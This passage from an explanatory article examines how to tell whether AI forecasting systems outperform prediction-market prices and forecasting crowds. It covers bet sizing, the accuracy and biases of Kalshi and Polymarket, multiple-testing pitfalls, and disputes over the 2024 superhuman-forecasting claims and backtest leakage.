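Gu and colleagues, writing in July 2026, worked out what replaces that link. Their "proper betting" starts from a scoring rule and derives the size of each bet from it. For the Brier score, the number of contracts is proportional to the gap between forecast and price. At the scale of the last example, that is 2 contracts for every percentage point, so 20 contracts for a 10-point gap. Their theorem then splits the expected profit into three parts:

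profit = gain in score + divergence − liquidity loss.

The gain in score is what Hanson's market maker would have paid. The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price, and for the Brier score it is the square of that distance. The liquidity loss is the extra amount a buyer pays because her own purchases raise the price.

In the example, 20 contracts bought at 60 cents earn $2 on average if the true probability is 70%. Of that, $1 is the gain in score and $1 is the divergence, 100 × 0.10². If only 10 contracts are on offer at 60 cents and the next 10 cost 64, the liquidity loss is 40 cents and the profit falls to $1.60. With an automated market maker of Hanson's type, the liquidity loss always equals the divergence, so the profit equals the gain in score.

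So a forecaster who is more accurate than the price makes money on average, as long as the liquidity loss is no larger than the divergence. A less accurate forecaster can also make money. If the true probability is 64%, the gain in score is −$0.20 but the divergence is still $1, so the less accurate forecaster earns 80 cents on average. Gu and colleagues also proved that any strategy other than proper betting, or a scaled version of it, will lose money for some forecaster who is more accurate than the market.

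For a single yes-or-no contract that second result is trivial, since all a bettor can do is pick the right side. It matters when she spreads her money over many contracts. Suppose a system disagrees with the price on ten events, each priced at 60 cents. On nine it forecasts 62% and the true probability is 57%. On the tenth it forecasts 80%, which is the true probability. Its average Brier score is better than the price's, because its advantage on the tenth event outweighs its slightly worse forecasts on the other nine. But if it buys one contract on each event, its expected loss is 3 cents on each of the nine and its expected gain is 20 cents on the tenth, a net loss of 7 cents. If it bets properly, it buys 4 contracts on each of the nine and 40 on the tenth, for an expected gain of $6.92.

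An AI system's trading losses are therefore weak evidence that its forecasts are less accurate than the market price, because the losses may come only from badly sized bets.

### The test on AI forecasts

Gu and colleagues tested the strategy on 94,453 forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events. The forecasts came from 18 versions of leading language models, some of which differed only in their prompts. They simulated the bets using the market's prices at the time of each forecast and assumed that no purchase would move the price. The table gives the results for five versions as a percentage of the money staked.

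| Model | Gain in score | Divergence | Return | 95% interval for the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 | 27.4 to 50.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | 16.7 to 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 | 14.4 to 41.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | 2.3 to 33.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 | −7.8 to 7.3 |

Five of the 18 versions scored significantly better than the market price. Luck alone would produce fewer than one on average. All five also earned significant returns, as did one version of GPT-5.5 that was less accurate than the price. The other twelve roughly broke even or lost money.

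Claude Fable 5 returned 29% with properly sized bets, but would have returned only about 2% with equal bets on every market. Gu and colleagues separately simulated four forecasters with identical Brier scores, all better than the market's, that differed in how often and how reliably they departed from the market price. Their returns ranged from 38% to 49%.

More than half of each positive return in the table comes from the divergence, which a real market would shrink. If the purchases had pushed prices up as fast as Hanson's market maker does, Gemini's 38.9% return would have fallen to 11.7% and GPT-5.5's gain would have become a loss. The simulation is therefore better evidence that some models outforecast the price than of how much money they could earn.

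Gu and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours the bot looked at contracts due to close in 2 to 14 days and adjusted its positions. It skipped contracts with unclear rules and those on whether a public figure would mention some topic, where language models do badly. It issued 1,605 forecasts and placed 396 orders, of which 236 filled, in 129 markets. After $26.31 in fees, the $200 became $360.67, a return of 80%.

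Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%. The paper reports a Sharpe ratio of 3.35, which is the average daily return divided by its standard deviation and scaled up to a year. A ratio that high would be exceptional if it lasted for years. Over 26 days, the average daily return was only about 0.9 standard errors above zero (3.35 × √(26 ÷ 365)), assuming that the days are independent, so luck could explain the gain. The paper's own 90% interval, 0.90 to 6.12, is much narrower than this formula implies. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for Kalshi's research arm, write that they were testing whether the strategy could survive real fees and spreads, not trying to establish a reliable trading profit. The pilot does show that a bot can place these bets on a live exchange and keep some of the gain after costs, at a scale of a few hundred dollars.

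### Kelly staking

Many gamblers and funds use a different rule for the size of a bet, which John Kelly published in 1956. It maximises the long-run growth rate of a bettor's money. For a "yes" contract, the share of her money to stake is

(*f* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*),

where *f* is her forecast and *q* is the price. With a forecast of 70% and a price of 60 cents, she stakes a quarter of everything she has. A win multiplies her money by 0.70 ÷ 0.60, or 1.17, and a loss multiplies it by 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. If the truth is 70%, her money grows by about 2.2% per bet.

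Those two multipliers are ratios of the probabilities that the forecast and the price gave to what happened. The growth rate of a Kelly bettor's money therefore equals her gain over the price on the logarithmic score, and overconfidence reduces it. If the truth is 64%, a bet of one contract still earns 4 cents on average, but if she stakes a quarter of her money each time, it shrinks by about 0.5% per bet. If she stakes half as much, it grows by about 0.3%. This is why many bettors stake only a fraction of what the formula recommends.

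In the simulations by Gu and colleagues, Kelly staking wiped out the bankrolls of many models, including the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that did best with proper betting. This may overstate the danger, because the paper gives one formula for all bets and lets bettors borrow when the stake exceeds their money. A correctly calculated Kelly stake on a yes-or-no contract never exceeds the bettor's money, because the formula for a "no" bet divides by *q* instead of 1 − *q*.

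Stakes can also help combine forecasts. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) proposes a scheme in which each language model submits a probability and a wager. The model earns its wager times its score advantage over the other models, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the wager. Its best wager is therefore proportional to the advantage it expects, so the wagers can serve as weights in a combined forecast. On question-answering and forecasting benchmarks, the combined forecasts were about as accurate as those from methods that set the weights centrally.

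### Questions that share an answer

All the sample sizes so far assume independent bets. Real bets come in clusters: sixteen Senate races on the same night depend partly on the same national swing, and seven contracts on January rainfall in Dallas depend on the same clouds. If the outcomes in a cluster of *m* bets have an average correlation of ρ, the cluster is worth about

*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

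independent bets. With a correlation of 0.2, sixteen Senate races are worth four. Adding more races barely helps, because at that correlation even an unlimited number from the same night would be worth only five.

Bots make the problem worse by forecasting the same event repeatedly. If a system favors the eventual winner of an election every day for three months, its developer can report 90 correct forecasts of a single event. The 94,453 forecasts that Gu and colleagues tested likewise cover far fewer events. The best-performing version of Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 1,113 events. They correctly calculated their intervals by resampling whole events rather than single forecasts. Readers cannot tell how much evidence a record contains if it gives the number of trades or forecasts but not the number of events.

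### Watching where the price goes next

Most of the noise in a betting record comes from the final outcome, which pays a dollar or nothing. Checking whether later prices move towards the forecast avoids most of that noise. Suppose a system forecasts 70% on contracts priced at 60 cents, and their prices rise to an average of 64 cents over the next week. If weekly price changes have a standard deviation of 8 cents, the average move reaches two standard errors after 4 × 8² ÷ 4² = 16 independent events, compared with 84 for the average profit at settlement.

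The saving depends on how fast other traders correct the price. If the price moves only 1 cent towards the forecast in a week, the same calculation gives 256 events, and waiting for the outcomes would be quicker.

Gu and colleagues give a version of their theorem for this situation. A trader holds a position proportional to the gap between forecast and price, and adjusts it whenever either changes. Her profit over each period depends only on the next price, so she can check whether she has an edge without waiting for the event. Their Kalshi bot traded this way. One contract paid if the US president signed any executive orders between 19 and 25 April. On 22 April "yes" cost 66 cents, but the bot's forecast was 31%, because the order then in the news had been signed on the 18th, a day too early to count. It bought 35 "no" contracts at 37 cents. "No" cost 68 cents two days later and 99 cents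 by the 27th.

A price move towards the forecast shows that the system anticipated other traders, but not that its forecast was right. If many traders later consult similar language models, the price will drift towards the models' shared mistakes as well as their insights. Also, if a researcher pairs a forecast made at noon with a price recorded that morning, the forecast will seem to predict news that broke before it was made.

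A predictable move also doesn't guarantee a profit, since a trader who sells before settlement pays the spread and two fees. Suppose a Kalshi contract has a 2-cent spread, and a trader buys when the midpoint is 60 cents and sells when it is 64. She buys at 61 cents and sells at 63, and after two fees of about 1.6 cents each, she loses about 1.3 cents. The test is best suited to showing that a system has information not reflected in the price.

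### One winner among many systems

Suppose 1,000 systems are said to beat the market, and 10 of them really do. Each takes a test that a system with no edge passes 5% of the time and a system with a real edge passes 80% of the time. On average, 8 of the 10 good systems pass, and so do 49.5 of the 990 others. A system that passes therefore has about a 14% chance (8 ÷ 57.5) of having a real edge.

The 1 in 100 is an assumption, and it should depend on how efficient the market is. The stronger the reasons to think that prices reflect public information, the smaller the share of systems that can have an edge, and the less a single significant result proves. If 1 system in 10 had an edge, a pass would mean a 64% chance that the edge is real. Nobody can profit by correcting a crowd forecast, so a much higher starting share is reasonable for claims to beat one. If that share is one half, a pass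 means a 94% chance. The same result on the same number of questions is therefore much better evidence of beating a crowd than of beating a market.

A single developer can also run into this problem. If a developer tries 20 prompts on the same past questions and none of the prompts gives the system any edge, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% significance level, assuming the results are independent. Someone who sees only the successful prompt can't tell that 19 others were tried. Public leaderboards at least show everyone who took part, so analysts can correct for the number of tests, as Dominus did for the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench.

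A pass can be made stronger evidence of a real edge in two ways. The first is a stricter threshold. If systems without an edge pass only once in 1,000 times, about one lucky system passes alongside the 8 good ones, and a system that passes has an 89% chance of having a real edge. For the 10-cent bet, this raises the number of independent bets needed for an 80% chance of passing from about 130 to about 325. The second is to retest the systems that passed on new questions. About 6.4 of the 8 good systems and 2.5 of the lucky ones would pass again, so a system that passed both tests would have a 72% chance of having a real edge, up from 14% after the first test.

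## How accurate prediction markets and crowds have been

The chance that an AI system has a real edge over a market depends on how often the price is wrong, and by how much. Researchers have measured this since 1988, when the University of Iowa ran a small market on that year's presidential election. The market's forecasts of the vote shares beat the opinion polls, according to Bürgi, Deng and Whelan's *Makers and Takers* (2026). Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) later compared the Iowa markets with 964 polls over five elections and found the market closer to the result 74% of the time. Its advantage was clearest more than 100 days before the vote. Polls are easier to beat that early because they measure how people would vote at the time, while traders can read the polls and allow for likely changes.

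A crowd of forecasters can be more accurate than a prediction market, depending on how their forecasts are combined. Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared the two in a geopolitical tournament with more than 2,400 participants. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the forecasters' probabilities, a result that *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) also cites. But the crowd beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for underconfidence. An AI that beats the simple average may therefore still be less accurate than the weighted and corrected one.

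Real money does not always make prediction markets more accurate. *Crowds Believe in You* cites research in which play-money markets forecast sports about as well as real-money ones, though real money improved accuracy on other events.

A market price can be accurate without matching the traders' average belief. Charles Manski showed in 2006 how the two can differ, using a model in which everyone stakes the same sum on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of 60 cents, each dollar buys fewer "yes" contracts than "no" contracts, so the two sides match only if 60% of the traders back "yes". If the "yes" buyers all believe 60% and the "no" buyers believe 0%, the average belief is 36%. If the "yes" buyers are certain and the "no" buyers believe just under 60%, the average is 84%. Other economists found that the price equals the average belief under particular assumptions about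 how much traders bet and how their opinions are spread. Manski's result limits what we can infer from a price about traders' opinions, but past outcomes can still show whether 60-cent contracts pay out 60% of the time.

### Prices against outcomes

The largest check is the study Tabarrok described, which covered about a million contracts and questions. It found that forecasts in twelve subject areas, made hours to years ahead, were well calibrated overall. Reichenbach and Walther reached a similar conclusion from 124 million trades on Polymarket. Reichenbach told Investment Officer, a financial news site, that prices there are "good estimates of the probabilities of future events", though traders buy too much of "yes" and of whichever option the site shows by default.

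Kalshi prefers this measure. In an exchange with researchers who had scored prediction markets by other methods, its representative told DL News that on calibration, "the true way to measure accuracy", Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate". But calibration is a weak test of forecasting skill, as Decker (2026) also complains in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*

Decker instead compared Brier scores with those of other forecasts on the same events. Prediction markets consistently beat simple statistical forecasts, and on armed conflict they beat ViEWS, Uppsala University's model of combat deaths. Bookmakers' odds were the only forecasts they did not consistently beat. *Wisdom of Crowds Rise of Prediction Markets* (2026) mentions a February 2026 Federal Reserve report that found that prediction markets had significant advantages over traditional tools for forecasting the economy. Gómez-Cram,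 Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, found that contracts on company earnings gave more accurate and less biased forecasts than stock analysts, who update rarely and may have conflicts of interest. These results make the market price a respectable benchmark, but they do not test market efficiency, which is a much higher standard than beating analysts.

Some accuracy figures are even less informative about efficiency. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) compares the prices of 679 of the largest Polymarket contracts a week before settlement with their outcomes. It counts a contract as well calibrated if the price was within 25 points of the outcome. The 515 contracts that passed had an average error of 3 points. But a contract that trades at 60 cents can't pass, even if 60% is exactly right,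 because the outcome is always 0 or 100. The contracts that passed were mostly ones whose result was nearly certain a week ahead. Over all 679, the average error works out at about 16 points a week before settlement and 9 points a day before.

A week before 28 February 2026, a contract on whether Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of office by that date cost 1.9 cents, and one on whether the United States would strike Iran cost 17 cents. Both paid out. Mancino and colleagues argue that any forecaster would have struggled with such events. That may be true of forecasters who relied on public sources, but officials planning the strikes knew more, so misses like these are at most evidence against strong-form efficiency. The price of 66.7 cents on Trump's 2024 victory a week ahead is not evidence of error, because an event with a probability of two thirds should fail to happen a third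 of the time.

### Long odds

The best-documented error is the favorite–longshot bias, in which bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. Bürgi and colleagues measured it on Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025, using 46,282 contracts from 12,403 events. After fees, people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, and people who paid more than 70 cents made small profits.

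The error is much smaller in probability than in money. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to their data is

profit in cents = −1.736 + 0.034 × price in cents.

The buyer of a 5-cent contract therefore loses about 1.6 cents on average, nearly a third of her stake, which means the contract pays out about 3.4% of the time. But a system that forecast 3.4% instead of 5% would improve on the price's Brier score by only 0.00025, and detecting the difference would take about 2,200 independent contracts of this kind.

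This bias violates a strict reading of weak-form efficiency, because the current price alone predicts which contracts are overpriced. An AI system that is given the Kalshi price and learns to adjust low prices downward may beat the price over thousands of contracts without knowing anything about the events. Its score would be evidence of a known bias in the market rather than of skill at forecasting events.

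The same trick might fail on Polymarket. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 588 million trades there and found that the size of the bias, and even its direction, depends on how the trades are averaged. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money staked, but the 95% interval runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The loss was 6.3% when every contract counted equally, but the same purchases gained 4.1% when every event counted equally, so that an election with thirty candidates counted once rather than thirty times.

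The typical cheap Polymarket contract paid out slightly more often than its price implied, by about a quarter of a percentage point. Cheap contracts still lost money on average because the overpriced ones were often the very cheapest, where a small pricing error is a large share of the stake. Adjusting every cheap price downward would therefore have made many forecasts worse.

The average return on purchases below 10 cents also varies by topic:

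| Topic | Every contract counts equally | Every dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% |

Politics and crypto are the only categories where bets on unlikely outcomes clearly lost money and bets on likely ones clearly made money under both methods. The sports figures are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In weather, the typical cheap contract was overpriced, but a disproportionate share of the money went to contracts that won, so a bot that sold contracts on unlikely temperatures would have made or lost money depending on how it spread its bets.

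Traders have not eliminated the bias, even though those on Kalshi who posted offers and waited earned 2.6% on contracts of 50 cents or more, often within days. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the markets were too small to attract professionals, that the risk put people off (the standard deviation of that return was 33%), and that few traders knew about the pattern. The bias looked weaker in early 2025. The slope of the fitted line fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021, as one would expect if traders had begun to exploit the bias.

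On Polymarket, buyers of contracts priced at 90 cents or more earned 0.83% before fees. At the current fee on political contracts, a buyer at 95 cents would pay about a quarter of a percentage point of that in fees. The remaining profit is too small to be strong evidence against Jensen's version of efficiency, under which only profits after all costs count.

Long shots on distant events are overpriced largely because traders who bet against them must wait for their money. Investment Officer noted that in January 2026 Polymarket gave the return of Jesus Christ before 2027 a 3% chance, about the same as the Netherlands winning the World Cup. A trader who bought "no" at 97 cents would earn 3.1% over almost a year, less than a bond that pays 4%. Page and Clemen (2013) found that long shots on Intrade were too expensive well before settlement but not close to it, and gave the same explanation.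 Waiting doesn't fully explain Kalshi's bias, because Bürgi and colleagues found it even in contracts within a day of closing, when waiting costs almost nothing.

### Volume, topic and time

If accurate prices come from well-funded competition, busy markets should be harder to beat than quiet ones, but the evidence for this is weak. Bürgi and colleagues sorted Kalshi contracts into five groups by volume and found the long-odds bias in all of them. The bias was worst in the quietest group, but it did not shrink steadily with volume across the other four. Asterisk found that volume mattered only in long-lasting markets. It also reports that prices on useful topics, such as wars and tariffs, became more accurate until early 2025 and have not improved since.

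These comparisons can mislead because people bet most on the events that interest them, and those may be harder or easier to forecast than the rest. Decker avoided this problem by studying what happens after elections, when Polymarket traders who won their bets tend to put part of the winnings into whatever else they trade. If the people who backed the winner also bet on New York weather, the weather markets receive extra money for reasons unrelated to how predictable the weather is. Decker found that this extra money changed neither the price nor its accuracy in the short run.

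An efficient market should respond this way to money that carries no new information. The experiment can't show what happens when a market grows large enough to make research worthwhile, because lucky winners bring more money but not better models. It does suggest that trading volume alone is a poor guide to how hard the market price is to outforecast.

Very thin markets have been less reliable. Kalshi's markets on COVID-19 averaged $8,000 each, according to Asterisk, and one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of 2021. The Omicron variant pushed cases past that number. On the play-money site Manifold, researchers placed trades at random and found that prices were still displaced weeks later, especially in markets with few traders. Random trades carry no information, so an efficient market would have reversed them quickly.

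Volume figures are unreliable. Fortune (2025) reported a Columbia University estimate that about 25% of Polymarket trading over three years was wash trading, in which users buy and sell the same contracts to simulate activity. Even without wash trading, totals depend on how they are calculated. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe put the money paid in their 588 million trades at $24.6 billion, while other researchers valued what appear to be the same trades at $67 billion. A firm's claim that its AI beat "a $10 million market" may therefore greatly overstate the competition the AI faced.

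How hard a market is to beat also depends on the topic and the time left. Errors on Kalshi shrink every day as closing approaches, with a steep drop on the last day. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that calibration in sports markets gets better and worse as the event nears, rather than improving steadily. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that in Kalshi's political markets, larger trades went with more compressed prices, meaning prices too close to 50%. So larger trades don't reliably come from better-informed people.

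*Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) summarises research which found that Polymarket's prices tended to move first on politics and entertainment, and Kalshi's on sports. An AI that beats Kalshi's price on an election may only be copying Polymarket's public price. That would be evidence against Kalshi's semi-strong efficiency, but weak evidence of forecasting skill.

Weak-form efficiency holds up better where prices move fastest. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (Young, 2026) describes a test on Polymarket's 15-minute bitcoin contracts, which pay according to whether bitcoin's price rises or falls. A model trained on 43 features of recent trading, including orders on the large crypto exchange Binance, forecast slightly worse than Polymarket's price, and simulated trading on its forecasts lost a little money.

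### Arbitrage on Polymarket

No-arbitrage is a weaker condition than efficiency, yet prices on Polymarket have often violated it. Saguillo and colleagues (2025) searched a year of its trades for sets of contracts that guaranteed a profit. Some of these sets were within one market, where "yes" and "no", or all the candidates in a race, cost more or less than a dollar in total. Others combined contracts from markets with logically linked outcomes. Saguillo and colleagues estimated that traders had made about $40 million from such trades, which required no skill at forecasting.

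That sum went to people who closed the gaps, so it measures both how often prices were inconsistent and how eagerly traders corrected them. The gaps also narrowed as markets grew. Tsang and Yang (2026) followed Polymarket's 2024 presidential market over its ten months and describe a market that matured. In the summary given by *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026), arbitrage gaps shrank as more people took part, and each trade moved the price less.

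### Who wins and who loses

Before fees, traders on an exchange can only take money from one another, so a trader can keep winning only if others keep losing. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of the profits. The winners mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them, while the losers accepted whatever price was available. Bürgi and colleagues found a similar divide on Kalshi, where people who accepted offers lost 31%, averaged over contracts, and people who posted them lost 10%. Part of a successful bot's income may therefore come from posting offers and waiting rather than from better forecasts.

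Concentrated profits don't prove skill, because with so many accounts, some would win big by luck alone. Skilled traders should keep winning, but researchers disagree about whether past winners do. Akey and colleagues found modest persistence from month to month and warned that the way the sample selects accounts might explain it. Gómez-Cram and colleagues classified 3.14% of 1.72 million accounts as skilled winners, Stephanie reports in *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds*. According to The Jerusalem Post, 44% of the skilled accounts stayed skilled, while most of the biggest winners had been lucky. If the classification reflected only luck, the share that stayed skilled should have been closer to 3%, so some of the skill is probably real.

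The skilled accounts were also usually the first to react to news, and they pushed prices towards the eventual outcome. This matches the research on the Iowa markets. If a few traders consistently beat the price using public information, that would contradict Fama's semi-strong form of market efficiency, though their profits may only cover the cost of their research, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's theory.

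Inside information explains little of the total. Suspected insiders moved prices faster than other traders did, but only in isolated markets, and Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits.

The average trader is the wrong benchmark for an AI system. Most accounts lose money, and the best 3% of traders largely set the price, so a system can beat most human traders and still forecast less accurately than the market price.

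### How much room is left above the price

Even an ideal forecaster would get many events wrong, since some outcomes depend on chance or on facts nobody can know in time. If prices and expert forecasters are already near the limit of what can be foreseen, AI systems will level off close to them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this for geopolitical forecasting, where they infer that skilled humans are already near that limit.

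In the best-known study, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. Thousands of people bet real money on American football, but the market's typical error was only about 3% smaller than that of a model that used just home advantage and each team's record of wins and losses. For film revenues, the market's typical error was only about 6% smaller than the model's.

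Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that the small percentages are partly an artefact of the comparison. Adding the teams' records to a model that used only home advantage, in effect telling it which teams were playing, had improved the football forecasts twice as much as then adding the market did. The film model already included how many screens a film would open on and how often people searched for it, which account for most of the difference between a blockbuster and an obscure film.

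Alexander's other argument is that sports leagues try to make games unpredictable by using salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this and looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The market's advantage was still small, with a typical error of 13.0 points against 13.5 for the model. Alexander was not persuaded, because even a lopsided football game is far less certain than most political questions. On Metaculus, the Pro forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 on the Brier score, while the sports markets beat it by 0.04.

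That comparison shows that the football figure doesn't apply to politics. It doesn't show that the Pros have room to improve, because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty, and some, such as "will the US bomb Canada next month", are easy for everyone. The 0.13 measures how much the Pros have already foreseen, while the limit concerns the uncertainty that remains after their forecasts.

The original argument has a similar gap. A market and a simple model may have nearly equal errors because little more can be known, or because both miss the same things. In sports, little more seems to be knowable. A student analysis from the Laidlaw Scholars Network found that Polymarket's forecasts of basketball games barely improved as tip-off approached, and Decker found that prediction markets and bookmakers, which have very different customers, are about equally hard to beat. In politics and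 economics, there is direct evidence that forecasts can be more accurate than the price, though it doesn't show how much more accurate. Cheap political contracts are biased, some accounts keep winning, and five AI versions outscored the price in the tests by Gu and colleagues.

Alexander guesses how well an AI would forecast if it surpassed the best humans by as much as markets surpass simple models, the elite forecasting team Samotsvety surpasses ordinary superforecasters, or chess computers surpass grandmasters. If a market gave a 50% chance to an event that then happened, the AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the comparison. The analogies are loose, and Alexander admits that he made up some of the conversions on a napkin. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%.

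A gain of 4 points implies a very large edge. Suppose the AI's probabilities are calibrated and it forecasts many contracts priced at 50 cents. Some of its forecasts would be above 50% and some below, and the events that happen would more often be ones with forecasts above 50%. For its average forecast on the events that happen to reach 54%, the variance *V* of its forecasts must satisfy 2*V* = 0.04, so the typical forecast is √0.02, or about 14 points, from the price. With the 62% anchor, it is about 24 points away.

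Edges that large would be easy to detect. A 14-point edge on a 50-cent contract takes about 50 independent bets to show up as profit, and about 190 questions to show up in the Brier score. So if AI systems reach even Alexander's lowest anchor, a few months of live forecasts on contracts priced around 50 cents should reveal it, unless other owners of similar systems have already corrected the prices.

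## Backtests on questions already resolved

A few months of live forecasts could reveal a large edge, but developers often want results sooner, so they run backtests. They ask a system about events that have already happened, try to limit it to information from before those events, and compare its forecasts with those that people or markets made at the time. A backtest can cover hundreds of questions in an afternoon, but it works only if the system has no access to the outcomes. Much of the dispute over the forecasting claims of 2024 was about whether the systems had access to the outcomes.

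### The claims of 2024

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that searches for news articles and has a language model reason about them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), the researchers took thousands of forecasting-site questions that had closed after the model's training data ended, and kept later news out of its searches. They then picked out the reasoning that had led to accurate forecasts and trained the model to produce more of it.

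Halawi and colleagues' system had an average Brier score of 0.179 and the crowd's was 0.149, so the crowd was more accurate. They argued that people forecast only the questions they feel confident about. When their system could also skip questions, using rules based on its known strengths, it beat the crowd. Traders can also choose their contracts, but that would not help them if prices were efficient.

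Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked twelve language models 31 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament and took the median answer. They reported that it was statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of 925 people. They collected the forecasts before the events happened, so this was not a backtest and no outcome could leak, but 31 questions is a very small sample.

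In September 2024, Phan, Zeng and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. The bot prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for articles, list reasons for and against, and give a probability. They tested it on 177 Metaculus questions that had resolved after October 2023, when they believed GPT-4o's knowledge ended. The bot was right on 87.7% of them, plus or minus 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd on 87.0%. They reasoned that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches a crowd is superhuman too.

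The 0.7-point difference is about one question out of 177. This kind of accuracy is also a crude measure, because a 51% forecast counts as much as a 99% forecast if the event happens. Phan and colleagues added that forecasting AIs were "similarly accurate" to prediction markets and far cheaper. But they had compared their bot with a crowd forecast on Metaculus, where nobody trades, so the test supported no claim about market prices.

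### The critics

FutureSearch answered these papers within days of the Center for AI Safety's announcement, in a post titled *Contra Papers Claiming Superhuman AI Forecasting*. The company disclosed at the top that it had an interest in the question, because much of its own work would be obsolete if simple systems could forecast at a superhuman level. Readers can check most of its objections for themselves.

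Schoenegger and colleagues counted two forecasters as equally good if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored about 0.19, so someone who answered 50% to every question, which scores 0.25, would have counted as equally good. The margin is also wider than the gap between superforecasters, at 0.146, and ordinary participants on Good Judgment's public site, at 0.195. A study of 31 questions could also easily miss an important difference, since detecting even a 10-point edge with Brier scores takes about 336 questions.

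FutureSearch thought the paper by Halawi and colleagues was by far the best of the four it examined, but called its title misleading. The system trailed the crowd by 0.03, and Halawi and colleagues had described 0.02 as a large margin elsewhere in the paper.

FutureSearch pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's bot beat the crowd only after a calibration step that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. Calibration also improves the forecasts of human crowds, as it did in the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied, so a fair test would calibrate both sides or neither.

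Halawi had already run the bot's published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023, and FutureSearch cited the result. A reader commenting on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the LessWrong version of the announcement, reported that the bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. A constant forecast of 50% would have trailed the bot by about as much as the bot trailed the crowd. Halawi had a competing system, and one commenter wanted someone else to repeat the test before trusting the result.

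Dan Hendrycks, who heads the center, publicly defended the claim, and a co-author of the report said the team had screened for leaks more strictly than critics assumed. One critic had suspected that the code ignored later edits to articles. He looked again and found that it did check update dates, though he doubted those dates were reliable. FutureSearch withdrew one criticism because it had misread the report as comparing the bot with five random users instead of the whole crowd.

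Some of the bot's faults were visible before any question resolved. A reader asked it whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030 and got 35%, then asked about 2040 and got 30%. If those were market prices, a trader could buy "no" on 2030 for 65 cents and "yes" on 2040 for 30 cents. At least one bet would pay a dollar, so she would make at least 5 cents whatever happened.

FutureSearch concluded that the AI systems of 2024 could beat experienced individual forecasters but were very unlikely to be close to the crowd in accuracy. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best "ostensibly surpass" the crowd but are still significantly less accurate than a group of experts.

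### Questions that give away their answers

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes the ways a backtest can reveal outcomes, including one that requires no information from the future. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can only have a known answer in 2025 if she died before then. A system that knows the date of the test can therefore deduce that the answer is "no".

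A forecaster can infer the answer to many resolved questions of the form "will this happen before 2036?", because by now they can only have resolved "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset of Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In the PROPHET dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason.

The flaw has a modest but not negligible effect on a score. If a system would normally score 0.18 on such questions and instead gets them exactly right, its average improves by about 0.007 when they make up 3.8% of the test and by 0.018 when they make up 10%. The 0.007 gain is too small to explain the strong performance of Halawi and colleagues' system. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that any system exploited the flaw. Researchers can remove it by using only questions for which every possible answer could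 already have been confirmed on the day of the test.

Questions written after the fact are worse, because their wording can reveal the answer. Some researchers use a language model to turn news articles into questions that someone could have asked beforehand. One dataset built this way includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the questions in this dataset were similarly overspecific, though they call the estimate subjective.

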